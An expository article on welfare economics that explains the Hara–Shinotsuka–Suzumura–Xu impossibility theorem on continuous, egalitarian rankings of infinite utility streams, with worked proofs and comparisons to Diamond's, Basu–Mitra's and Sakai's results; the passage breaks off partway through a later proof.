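# The Hara–Shinotsuka–Suzumura–Xu theorem: continuity against egalitarian equity in ranking infinite utility streams

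## Infinite utility streams and the theorems of Diamond and of Basu and Mitra

The Hara–Shinotsuka–Suzumura–Xu theorem is an impossibility result in welfare economics, which studies how to judge one state of society better or worse than another. In 2008, Chiaki Hara, Tomoichi Shinotsuka, Kotaro Suzumura and Yongsheng Xu proved that a ranking of infinite sequences of generations' utilities cannot both be continuous and count every transfer from a richer generation to a poorer one as an improvement, unless the ranking contains a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Continuity here means, roughly, that a tiny change in everyone's utility never overturns a strict judgement. The theorem grew out of two earlier ones, by Peter Diamond in 1965 and by Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra in 2003, which concern impartiality between generations and need somewhat different assumptions.

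All three theorems are about utility streams. A utility stream is an infinite sequence (x1, x2, x3, ...) in which x1 is the utility of the first generation, x2 that of the second, and so on, with every value between a fixed floor and ceiling. Economists who study saving, growth or climate policy compare plans whose effects have no known last date, and they usually model these effects as an endless sequence. The model assumes that each generation lives for one period and that population is constant, and it leaves out inequality within a generation. Philosophers who work on infinite ethics face the same formal problem, and Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) survey both literatures in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*.

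Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that when people live does not affect the value of their happiness, so a utilitarian must care about future generations as much as the present one. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that a preference for one generation over another arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination". Zame (2007) quotes both in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*

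With finitely many generations, a utilitarian could add up the utilities. With infinitely many, the streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both have an infinite total, so their totals cannot be used to rank them. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, recounts that Ramsey ran into this difficulty and used a discount rate in some of his work. Discounting multiplies each generation's utility by a weight that shrinks with time, which makes the total finite but no longer treats generations equally. The size of the rate matters greatly. A dollar invested now for people living 200 years from now must return about 16 dollars to be worthwhile at a rate of 1.4 percent, and about 206 dollars at 2.7 percent.

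Lauwers also gives an example in which n generations use a forest lightly and get 0.1 each, the next n fell it and get 1 each, and everyone afterwards gets 0. The alternative is a sustainable harvest that gives every generation 0.25. If the discount weights add up to one, the sustainable plan scores 0.25, while felling the forest scores about 0.30 with the best choice of n. Cutting the discount rate only postpones the felling, since the best n rises from about 30 periods at 2.7 percent to about 57 at 1.4 percent. Examples like this are a large part of the reason to ask whether some other ranking could treat generations alike.

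### The definitions

A social evaluation relation specifies which streams are at least as good as which. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. If each is at least as good as the other, they are equally good. The relation may leave some pairs of streams unranked. For instance, suppose x is at least as good as y exactly when no generation has less in x than in y. Then (2, 2, 2, ...) is strictly better than (1, 1, 1, ...), but (1, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, ...) are unranked.

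An ordering is a social evaluation relation that compares every pair of streams and is transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z. For example, ranking streams by the utility of the worst-off generation is an ordering, and it puts (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) above (0, 5, 5, 5, ...).

A social welfare function assigns each stream a real number and ranks streams by that number. For example, the function that assigns each stream the utility of its worst-off generation gives 1 to (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) and 0 to (0, 5, 5, 5, ...). Every social welfare function produces an ordering, because the real numbers are completely and transitively ordered. But some orderings do not come from any social welfare function, and Basu and Mitra's theorem is about such a case.

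Defining a small change requires a measure of how far apart two streams are. The sup distance is the largest difference in any one generation's utility or, if there is no largest, the supremum, which is the smallest number that no difference exceeds. The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, ...) are only 0.1 apart even though every generation's utility differs, while (0, 0, 0, ...) and (1, 0, 0, ...) are 1 apart even though only the first generation's does.

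Continuity combines upper and lower semi-continuity. When x is strictly better than y, upper semi-continuity requires x to be strictly better than every stream close enough to y, and lower semi-continuity requires every stream close enough to x to be strictly better than y. A ranking based on a poverty line can satisfy one condition without the other. Suppose a planner puts all streams in which every generation has at least 1 into a top class, puts all other streams into a bottom class, and is indifferent within each class. Then (1, 1, 1, ...) is strictly better than (0, 0, 0, ...), but (0.999, 1, 1, ...) is not, and replacing 0.999 with a number closer to 1 doesn't help as long as it is below 1. Lower semi-continuity therefore fails. Upper semi-continuity holds because a stream in the bottom class has some generation below 1, and a small enough change leaves that generation below 1. Now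 suppose the top class instead holds only streams whose utilities all exceed 1 by at least some positive margin, which can differ between streams. Lower semi-continuity then holds, but upper semi-continuity fails because (2, 2, 2, ...) is strictly better than (1, 1, 1, ...) but only as good as (1.001, 1.001, 1.001, ...), or any other constant stream above 1.

Anonymity is the formal version of Sidgwick's principle. It requires that swapping the utilities of two generations leave a stream equally good, so (1, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, ...) are equally good. In an ordering, repeated swaps extend this to any rearrangement of finitely many generations. Most of the literature does not allow infinite rearrangements, because they would make (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, ...) equally good. Both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement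 of the other, yet no generation does worse in the second stream and infinitely many do better.

Under the strong Pareto principle, one stream is better than another if some generation gains and none loses, so (1, 0, 0, ...) is better than (0, 0, 0, ...). Under the weak Pareto principle, a stream is better if every generation gains. The weak principle does not rank that pair, but it ranks (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) above (0, 0, 0, ...). Even the weak principle therefore rules out some natural rankings, such as ranking streams by the greatest lower bound of their utilities. The utilities 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... have no smallest member, but their greatest lower bound is 0, so this ranking ties the two streams.

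### Diamond's theorem

Tjalling Koopmans found in 1960 that a planner who accepts a set of reasonable-looking axioms must be impatient, that is, must prefer that high utility come early. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) asked how far this impatience can be avoided. One of his answers, which he credits to Menahem Yaari, is that no ordering of utility streams satisfies anonymity, the strong Pareto principle and continuity in the sup distance together.

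The proof needs just one cleverly built stream. Let u consist of blocks of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, each block twice as fine as the one before:

u = (0, 1, 0, 1/2, 1, 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1, ...)

Let v be the stream u with its first 0 changed to 1. By strong Pareto, v is strictly better than u, since the first generation gains and nobody loses. Yet finite rearrangements of u come arbitrarily close to v. For example, one rearrangement moves the 1 from the block with spacing 1/4 to the first generation, shifts the other numbers in that block one place later, and puts the first generation's 0 in the vacant place at the start of the block.

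| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| u rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| v | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

The rearranged stream differs from v in four places, by 1/4 in each, so the sup distance between them is 1/4. Using the block of spacing 1/2^k in the same way gives a rearrangement within 1/2^k of v. By anonymity, each rearrangement is exactly as good as u. The rearrangements converge to v as k grows, so by continuity v is also exactly as good as u, which contradicts strong Pareto.

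The first generation's gain of 1 has, in effect, been split into losses so small that they vanish in the sup distance. The number of losses grows as fast as their size shrinks. This requires blocks of every fineness, and therefore infinitely many generations.

The argument does not use all of Diamond's assumptions. Lower semi-continuity is enough by itself. Since v is strictly better than u, every stream close enough to v must also be strictly better than u, but some of these streams are rearrangements of u, which anonymity makes only as good as u. Upper semi-continuity is also enough by itself, because some rearrangements of v are similarly close to u. Neither version uses completeness. The conflict also remains when strong Pareto is replaced by weak Pareto, since Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel showed in 2003 that no continuous ordering satisfies both anonymity and weak Pareto.

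### An ordering without continuity

Continuity looks like the most technical of Diamond's conditions, and it depends on how one measures closeness between streams. Without it, the conflict disappears. Svensson (1980) proved in *Equity Among Generations* that a complete and transitive ranking of utility streams can satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto.

His argument starts from the comparisons that follow from the two principles together. A stream x ranks above y if some finite rearrangement of x gives every generation at least as much as y does, and some generation more. For example, (0, 2, 1, 1, ...) ranks above (1, 0, 1, 1, ...), because swapping its first two entries gives (2, 0, 1, 1, ...). These comparisons never form a loop, because a loop would put some stream above itself. A finite rearrangement of that stream would then give some generation more and none less, which is impossible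 because rearranging finitely many utilities leaves their sum unchanged.

The resulting relation leaves many pairs of streams unranked. For instance, it does not rank (1, 3, 2, 2, 2, ...) against (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, ...), since no swap makes either stream dominate the other. To rank the remaining pairs, Svensson used an extension theorem in the tradition of Edward Szpilrajn, who showed in 1930 that any partial order extends to a complete one. The extension keeps every strict comparison already made, so the complete ordering still satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity. Szpilrajn's theorem relies on the axiom of choice and gives no description of the ordering, which limits its practical use.

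Zame argued that any such ordering must be indifferent between almost all pairs of streams, in the sense of outer measure. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, gave a counterexample by slightly changing Svensson's construction. They group streams that are finite rearrangements of one another and then extend the partial order on the groups, so that the only ties are those anonymity requires. If one draws two streams at random, with each generation's utility uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of a tie is then zero. Zame's error was to add the inner measures of two sets, which is valid for measurable sets but not in general. His other theorems do not depend on this step.

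### Basu and Mitra's theorem

A planner may want a social welfare function, which assigns a real number to each stream, rather than only an ordering. In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003), Basu and Mitra dropped the continuity requirement and proved that no social welfare function, even a discontinuous one, satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto. Svensson's ordering therefore exists, but no social welfare function represents it.

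Their proof works even if every generation's utility is either 0 or 1. They list all the fractions strictly between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, ..., and assign the nth fraction to the nth generation. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream that gives utility 1 to the generations whose fraction is below p and 0 to the rest. For p = 0.45, the stream begins (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, ...). As p rises, further generations get utility 1 and none lose it.

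Let y(p) be x(p) with one of its zeros raised to 1. Suppose a social welfare function W had both properties. By strong Pareto, W(y(p)) is larger than W(x(p)), so for each p the two values are the endpoints of an interval of positive length.

The intervals for different values of p cannot overlap. If q is larger than p, infinitely many fractions lie between them, so x(q) has ones in infinitely many places where x(p) has zeros, whereas y(p) has only a single extra one. If x(q) also has a one in that place, every generation gets at least as much under x(q) as under y(p), and infinitely many get more. If x(q) has a zero there, we can swap the extra one in y(p) with a zero in one of the places where x(q) gained a one. By anonymity the resulting stream has the same W value as y(p), and it compares with x(q) as in the first case. In both cases W(x(q)) is larger than W(y(p)), so the whole interval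 for q lies above the interval for p.

That yields as many separate intervals on the number line as there are real numbers between 0 and 1, which is uncountably many. Each interval contains a rational number, and separate intervals contain different ones. Since there are only countably many rational numbers, no such W can exist.

Basu and Mitra's theorem implies Diamond's, even though it doesn't assume continuity. An ordering that is continuous in the sup distance and satisfies strong Pareto can always be represented by a social welfare function, a fact that goes back to Diamond's paper, and Basu and Mitra's proof rules that function out. The direct proof of Diamond's theorem with the stream u is still useful because it also covers incomplete rankings, which no social welfare function can represent.

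If the Pareto principle is weakened, a social welfare function that satisfies anonymity can exist in some settings. If utilities are whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the utility of the worst-off generation is a social welfare function that satisfies anonymity and weak Pareto. Ram Sewak Dubey and Mitra proved in 2011 that such a function exists if and only if the possible utility levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, with no lowest and no highest member. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, proved that the same condition applies under a somewhat stronger principle, on which a stream is better if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. For whole-number utilities, their function first compares how many generations are at the lowest level (fewer is better), then how many are at the next level, and so on,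 stopping at the first level that has infinitely many. Under either principle, no such function exists when utility can take any value between 0 and 1, since that range contains the levels ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ..., which are ordered like the integers.

### Impartiality is not equality

Economists often call anonymity an equity axiom, and it is one in the sense that it forbids a planner to favour a generation because of its date. But it does not determine whether an equal distribution is better than an unequal one. For example, a planner who compares (1, 3, 2, 2, 2, ...) with (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, ...) by adding up the utilities of the generations that differ finds a tie, 4 against 4. A planner who adds up their square roots prefers the equal stream, and one who adds up their squares prefers the unequal one, by 10 to 8. With non-negative utilities, each of these methods treats generations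 alike and ranks a stream higher whenever some generation gains and none loses. Each can also be extended to an ordering of all streams by Szpilrajn's argument. Anonymity and strong Pareto are therefore compatible with liking inequality between generations, disliking it, or being indifferent to it.

Lauwers calls anonymity a procedural notion of equity, since swapping utilities between generations leaves their distribution unchanged, and calls principles that judge changes in the distribution consequentialist. Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues start from the same observation in *Continuity and Egalitarianism in the Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (2007), the discussion-paper version of the 2008 article. They replace anonymity with the requirement that moving utility from a richer generation to a poorer one, without loss and without reversing their positions, makes a stream strictly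 better. They also drop the Pareto principle, which the proofs of Diamond and of Basu and Mitra require.

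## The 2008 theorem and its proof

The idea that moving resources from rich to poor is an improvement comes from the study of income inequality. As Dubey and Laguzzi recount in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020), Arthur Pigou hinted at it in 1912, and Hugh Dalton wrote in 1920 that a transfer from the richer of two people to the poorer reduces inequality. The 2008 theorem applies two versions of this idea to generations.

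### The two equity principles

Suppose generation j is richer than generation i in stream x. Let y be the stream that results when j gives i an amount ε > 0, j still has at least as much as i afterwards, and every other generation keeps what it had:

yi = xi + ε ≤ xj − ε = yj

The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle requires y to be strictly better than x. For example, (0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, ...) must be better than (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, ...), because the first generation has given 0.2 to the second. The dates of the two generations make no difference. The principle assumes that a unit of utility means the same for every generation, since a transfer "without loss" would otherwise be meaningless. Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2006) note this in *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation*, an earlier draft of the 2008 article.

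The Lorenz domination principle covers redistribution among any finite number of generations at once. Take two streams x and y that differ only within the first n generations, and sort those n utilities from lowest to highest in each stream. Then y Lorenz dominates x if two conditions hold:

- The n utilities have the same total in both streams.
- For every m up to n, the m lowest utilities in y add up to at least as much as the m lowest in x, and for some m they add up to more.

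The principle requires y to be strictly better than x whenever y Lorenz dominates x. In the example above, the first three utilities of the unequal stream are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in ascending order, with running totals 0.1, 0.6 and 1.5. After the transfer they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with running totals 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5.

A Pigou–Dalton transfer always produces a Lorenz-dominating stream, so the Lorenz domination principle implies the Pigou–Dalton principle. The m lowest utilities have the smallest total of any group of m generations. A transfer leaves a group's total unchanged if the group contains both of the generations involved or neither, and raises it if the group contains only the poorer one. If the group contains only the richer one, its total falls, but it is still at least as large as the total of the same group with the richer generation replaced by the poorer one. So the smallest total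 never falls, and it rises when m is the number of generations that were no better off than the recipient before the transfer.

Conversely, a finite chain of Pigou–Dalton transfers, followed if necessary by a reordering of the generations, leads from any stream to any stream that Lorenz dominates it. Reordering may be needed because a transfer may not reverse the positions of the two generations. For example, (0.3, 0.7, 0, 0, ...) Lorenz dominates (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, ...), but to get there a transfer must first produce (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0, ...), and the first two generations must then swap. The Pigou–Dalton principle applies to each transfer, but it does not compare the first and last streams in a chain, and it does not cover swaps. Transitivity and anonymity supply these comparisons, so the two principles are equivalent for a relation that satisfies both conditions. Without those conditions, the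 Lorenz principle is stronger.

### The two theorems

Hara and colleagues prove two impossibility results. Theorem 1 states that no acyclic social evaluation relation satisfies both the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle and upper semi-continuity in the sup distance. Theorem 2 states that no social evaluation relation, acyclic or not, satisfies both the Lorenz domination principle and upper semi-continuity.

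Acyclicity is a weak condition that forbids only loops of strict preference, so a planner who ranks A above B and B above C may still leave A and C tied or unranked. Neither theorem assumes a Pareto principle, anonymity, completeness or transitivity, so even a planner who is indifferent to a gain for everyone and cannot compare most pairs of streams faces the contradiction. Both theorems concern only strict preference, so it does not matter which streams the planner considers equally good.

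### A numerical proof

The proofs rely on Lemma 6 of a 2006 article by the economist Toyotaka Sakai. Sakai proved that there is a stream x and a sequence of streams that begins with an improvement on x and continues through further improvements, yet converges back to x. Each improvement consists of finitely many Pigou–Dalton transfers.

A simple example starts from x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), in which rich and poor generations alternate forever. The next three streams are as follows.

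| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x(1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x(2) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x(3) | 7/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |

One transfer of 1/2 from generation 1 to generation 2 turns x into x(1). Two transfers turn x(1) into x(2). Generation 3, which has 1, gives 1/4 to generation 1, which has 1/2, and both end up with 3/4. Generation 2, which has 1/2, gives 1/4 to generation 4, which has nothing, and both end up with 1/4. Four transfers of 1/8 then turn x(2) into x(3). Generations 5 and 7 give to generations 1 and 3, and generations 2 and 4 give to generations 6 and 8.

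In general, the first 2^n generations in x(n) have either 1 − 1/2^n or 1/2^n, and all later generations have what they had in x. To reach x(n+1), each of the first 2^n generations makes one transfer with a generation that has not yet taken part. Each transfer moves utility from a richer generation to a poorer one and leaves the two equal, so it is an improvement under the Pigou–Dalton principle. But each generation's utility in x(n) differs from its utility in x by at most 1/2^n. Generation 1 gives up half its utility in the first transfer, then recovers nearly all of it as more of the other rich generations share the loss.

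Suppose a relation satisfies both the Pigou–Dalton principle and upper semi-continuity. By Pigou–Dalton, x(1) is strictly better than x. By upper semi-continuity, x(1) is also strictly better than every stream close enough to x. If a distance of 0.01 is close enough, x(1) is strictly better than x(7), which is 1/128, or about 0.008, from x. But 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 transfers lead from x(1) to x(7), and each makes the stream strictly better. These comparisons form a loop, so the relation is not acyclic. If the distance must be smaller, a later stream in the sequence gives a longer loop in the same way, which proves Theorem 1.

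Theorem 2 follows from the same streams in fewer steps. Since a finite chain of transfers turns x(1) into x(7), x(7) Lorenz dominates x(1), and the Lorenz principle requires x(7) to be strictly better than x(1). As before, upper semi-continuity requires x(1) to be strictly better than x(7). These requirements contradict each other by the definition of "strictly better", so the proof does not need acyclicity.

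Theorem 1, by contrast, would be false without acyclicity. Suppose a planner ranks y above z exactly when a single transfer of some amount ε produces y from a stream less than ε/10 away from z. This planner approves every transfer, satisfies upper semi-continuity, and never ranks two streams each above the other. The planner ranks x(1) above x(5), because the transfer from x to x(1) moves 1/2 and x(5) is only 1/32 from x. But the planner also approves all 30 transfers that lead from x(1) to x(5), so these judgements form a loop.

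Every transfer in the example leaves the two generations equal, and some versions of the Pigou–Dalton principle do not cover such transfers. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, require the donor to remain strictly richer than the recipient. The theorem still holds, because each transfer can move a third of the gap instead of half. The first transfer then leads to (2/3, 1/3, 1, 0, ...), and the next two lead to (7/9, 2/9, 8/9, 1/9, 1, 0, ...). The distance from x shrinks by a third in each round instead of by half, so it takes 1,022 transfers instead of 126 to come back within 0.01 of x.

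### Why the number of generations matters

No finite chain of transfers can return to its starting point, because each transfer lowers the sum of the squares of the two utilities involved. A relation that ranks one stream above another exactly when such a chain connects them is therefore acyclic. If the chain may also include reorderings of finitely many generations, the relation satisfies the Lorenz principle, and it stays acyclic because reordering leaves the sum of squares unchanged. The contradiction arises only when we use upper semi-continuity to rank x(1) above x(7).

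With finitely many generations, a continuous ordering can satisfy both equity principles. One such ordering ranks distributions by the sum of squared utilities, with a lower sum counting as better. It violates every Pareto principle, but none is required so far. Ranking by the sum of square roots, with a higher sum counting as better, would satisfy the Pareto principles as well as the equity principles. The sum of squares is continuous because small changes in utility change it only slightly. For ten generations with utilities between 0 and 1, changing each utility by at most 0.01 changes the sum by at most 0.2.

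With infinitely many generations there is no such limit. Compared with x, the sum of squares is lower by 1/2 in x(1), by 3/4 in x(2) and by 7/8 in x(3), and the reduction approaches 1. By this measure, the total reduction in inequality grows while the change for any one generation approaches zero. Diamond's proof also spreads a change over more and more generations in smaller and smaller amounts, but the change there is a gain to one generation, and the proof uses anonymity where this one uses transfers.

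The argument also depends on utility being finely divisible. If utilities could only be whole numbers, any two different streams would be at least 1 apart in the sup distance, so every ranking would be continuous. Hara and colleagues avoid this by allowing every bounded stream of non-negative real numbers. The example uses only utilities between 0 and 1, so the theorems also hold if utility has a fixed ceiling.

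### Lower semi-continuity

Both theorems also hold with lower semi-continuity in place of upper. For this case Hara and colleagues cite a different lemma of Sakai's (Lemma 4) and say that the proofs are similar. Lower semi-continuity concerns streams close to the better of two streams, not the worse, so the proof requires a different example from the sequence above, one in which small changes make the better stream less equal.

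Let z = (0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25, ...), and let y be the same stream with its first two utilities equalised, so that y = (0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, ...). A single transfer leads from z to y, so y is strictly better than z. Let w be y with the gap in each of the next 25 pairs of generations widened from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.76, 0.24). Each generation's utility in w is within 0.01 of its utility in y. If that is close enough, lower semi-continuity makes w strictly better than z.

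But transfers also lead from w to z. Each of the 25 generations with 0.76 gives 0.01 to generation 1, which rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Generation 2 gives 0.01 to each of the 25 generations with 0.24, and falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The result is z. All 50 transfers go from a richer generation to a poorer one without reversing their positions, so they complete a cycle. The Lorenz principle directly implies that z is strictly better than w, which is again a contradiction. For a smaller distance, the same construction works with a smaller gap and more pairs.

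### Sakai's earlier theorem

Much of the credit for Theorem 1 belongs to Sakai, who proved in 2006 that no quasi-transitive relation satisfies both the Pigou–Dalton principle and either half of continuity. Quasi-transitivity means that if A is strictly better than B and B is strictly better than C, then A is strictly better than C. This is a stronger condition than acyclicity, which only rules out loops of strict preference. Hara and colleagues weakened the consistency condition to acyclicity, and removed it altogether by using the Lorenz principle.

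Sakai also stated continuity slightly differently. His upper semi-continuity requires that if every stream in a converging sequence is at least as good as a given stream y, then so is the limit. The example proves his theorem as well. By quasi-transitivity, x(2), x(3) and all later streams are strictly better than x(1). They converge to x, so upper semi-continuity requires x to be at least as good as x(1). This contradicts the fact that x(1) is strictly better than x.

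The two versions of continuity are equivalent for a complete relation but not for an incomplete one. Hara and colleagues conclude that the impossibility holds under either version. This is true of quasi-transitive relations, complete relations, and relations that satisfy the Lorenz principle, but not of every acyclic relation. Suppose a planner judges y at least as good as x only when the two streams are identical or a single transfer leads from x to y. This relation is acyclic, satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, and meets both halves of Sakai's continuity condition. It avoids the impossibility because it does not rank x(1) against x(3) or any later stream, so the continuity condition has no sequence of judgements to apply to. Theorem 1 therefore depends on the version of continuity in which a strict preference must persist under small changes.

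### From the drafts to the published theorem

The project began in December 2003 with a ten-page discussion paper by Suzumura and Shinotsuka (2003), *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation*. By August 2006 all four authors had written a draft under the same title. Its theorems still assumed the weak Pareto principle, as the word "Paretian" suggests.

The 2006 proof starts from a stream of positive utilities that shrink towards zero, such as (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...). By weak Pareto, this stream is strictly better than (0, 0, 0, ...). The proof then redistributes utility in rounds. In each round, every generation with more than two-thirds of the highest utility gives the excess to a generation with less than one-third of the highest, and no two give to the same generation. In the first round, generation 1 gives 1/3 to generation 3, and the stream becomes (2/3,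 1/2, 7/12, 1/8, ...). Every round cuts the highest utility by a third, so after 12 rounds every generation has less than 0.01. After enough rounds, the highest utility is so close to zero that, by upper semi-continuity, the original stream must be strictly better than the redistributed one. But Pigou–Dalton makes every transfer an improvement, so the rankings form a loop.

This proof uses Pareto only once, to establish that the original stream is better than zero for everyone. The June 2007 version needs no Pareto principle because it uses Sakai's lemma, where the first strict preference comes from a transfer. This makes the result harder to reject, since a critic of the 2006 theorem could have blamed weak Pareto, which counts a stream as better even when the gains of later generations shrink towards zero.

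The Lorenz principle became stronger at the same time. In the 2006 draft it only forbade ranking the less equal stream strictly above the more equal one, whereas the final version requires the more equal stream to be strictly better. This change was necessary without Pareto, because a ranking that treats all streams as equally good satisfies the 2006 version and is continuous.

At the end of the article, Hara and colleagues compare their assumptions with those of Diamond and Sakai:

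| Theorem | Consistency | Continuity in the sup distance | Pareto principle | Equity principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Complete and transitive | Upper and lower | Strong | Anonymity |
| Sakai | Quasi-transitive | Upper or lower | None | Pigou–Dalton |
| Theorem 1 | Acyclic | Upper or lower | None | Pigou–Dalton |
| Theorem 2 | None | Upper or lower | None | Lorenz domination |

The comparison somewhat overstates how much the theorem differs from Diamond's, since Diamond's proof works without completeness and with only one half of continuity. The larger differences are in the last two columns. Diamond needs a Pareto principle to get a strict preference, because anonymity never makes one stream strictly better than another. The Pigou–Dalton and Lorenz principles already imply strict preferences, so the 2008 theorem doesn't need a Pareto principle.

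Basu and Mitra's theorem does not fit in the table because it assumes a social welfare function instead of continuity. Since such a function always produces an ordering, their theorem does not apply to the incomplete and intransitive relations that Theorems 1 and 2 cover.

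## Weaker equity axioms and other measures of closeness

Theorems 1 and 2 require equalising changes to be strict improvements and measure closeness by the sup distance. Weakening the equity principles removes the conflict with continuity unless the planner also accepts the weak Pareto principle. Changing the distance removes it only if many small changes count as a large one.

### Transfers that must not make things worse

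Hara and colleagues define a weak form of each equity principle. Under the weak Pigou–Dalton principle, if a transfer leads from x to y, x is not strictly better than y. Under the weak Lorenz principle, x is not strictly better than y whenever y Lorenz dominates x. A planner may welcome a transfer, be indifferent to it, or have no view.

Universal indifference, which ranks all streams as equally good, satisfies both weak principles and is continuous. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) uses the same ranking to show that its Pareto axiom does not follow from anonymity and continuity. The weak equity principles are therefore interesting only when combined with a Pareto principle, and the choice of Pareto principle matters.

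The very weak Pareto principle applies only when every generation gains by more than some fixed positive amount. With finitely many generations, it is equivalent to weak Pareto, because the smallest of finitely many gains is positive. With infinitely many, it is weaker, since it does not imply that (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) is better than (0, 0, 0, ...).

Hara and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that the weak equity principles are compatible with continuity and the very weak Pareto principle. Their example is a relation R*, on which x is at least as good as y unless y exceeds x by some fixed positive margin in every generation:

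x R* y if and only if inf (yn − xn) ≤ 0

Stream x is strictly better than y exactly when x exceeds y in every generation by at least some fixed positive amount, and every other pair ties. The very weak Pareto principle holds by construction. Continuity holds because, for example, a stream that exceeds y by at least 0.1 in every generation also exceeds every stream within 0.05 of y by at least 0.05. The weak equity principles hold because redistribution among finitely many generations leaves all later generations unchanged, so neither stream exceeds the other in every generation and the two tie. R* satisfies anonymity for the same reason.

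R* is complete, and its strict preference is transitive, but its indifference is not. Hara and colleagues give this counterexample:

- (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 2, 1, 1, ...) tie, because they differ only in the second generation.
- (1, 2, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) tie, because the second generation has 2 in both.
- (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) is strictly better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), because every generation has 1 more.

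### The infimum rule

A planner can satisfy the same axioms without giving up transitivity. The infimum rule ranks streams by the greatest lower bound of their utilities, and each axiom is easy to check:

- A transfer raises the poorer generation and leaves the richer one with at least as much as the poorer one now has. The lower of the two utilities therefore rises, and the infimum cannot fall.
- If y Lorenz dominates x, the lowest of the n utilities involved is at least as high in y as in x, so again the infimum cannot fall.
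- If every generation gains more than 0.1, the infimum rises by at least 0.1.
- If no generation's utility changes by more than 0.01, the infimum changes by at most 0.01.

The rule is a social welfare function, so it is also an ordering. It gives the three streams in the counterexample the values 1, 1 and 2. More is therefore possible than Proposition 1 indicates.

Chambers (2009), in *Intergenerational equity*, proved that the infimum rule is one of only four social welfare functions that satisfy a weak monotonicity condition and two invariance conditions, one for ordinal changes of the utility scale and one for joining streams together. The other three are the supremum, the limit inferior and the limit superior. The last two are the lowest and highest levels that a stream's utilities keep coming close to, however far into the future one looks. The supremum violates even the weak Pigou–Dalton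 principle, because a transfer from (1, 0, 0, ...) to (1/2, 1/2, 0, ...) lowers it from 1 to 1/2. The two limits satisfy the principle only because changing the utilities of finitely many generations does not affect them.

Sakai (2016), in *Limit representations of intergenerational equity*, showed that this neglect is hard to avoid. He considered orderings that satisfy anonymity, the very weak Pareto principle, continuity in the sup distance, and the condition that a loss to the first generation never makes a stream worse if all the others gain by a fixed amount. Any such ordering treats two streams as equally good if they agree from some generation onwards, so it is indifferent to every transfer. The result does not apply to the infimum rule, which violates the last condition by ranking (0, 2, 2, 2, ...) below (1, 1, 1, 1, ...).

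Even the infimum rule favors equality only weakly. It ranks (1/2, 1/2, 1, 1, ...) above (0, 1, 1, 1, ...), because the transfer raises the only generation at the bottom. But it is indifferent to every transfer that starts from (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), because infinitely many generations still have 0 afterwards.

### Weak Pareto restores the conflict

Proposition 2 replaces the very weak Pareto principle with weak Pareto, and the impossibility returns. No social evaluation relation satisfies the weak Lorenz principle, upper semi-continuity and weak Pareto together.

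The proof starts from x = (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), which is strictly better than (0, 0, 0, ...) by weak Pareto. Let xn be the stream that results when the first n generations share their utility equally and the later ones keep what they had. The first three streams in the sequence are:

- x1 = (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...)
- x2 = (3/4, 3/4, 1/4, 1/8, ...)
- x3 = (7/12, 7/12, 7/12, 1/8, ...)

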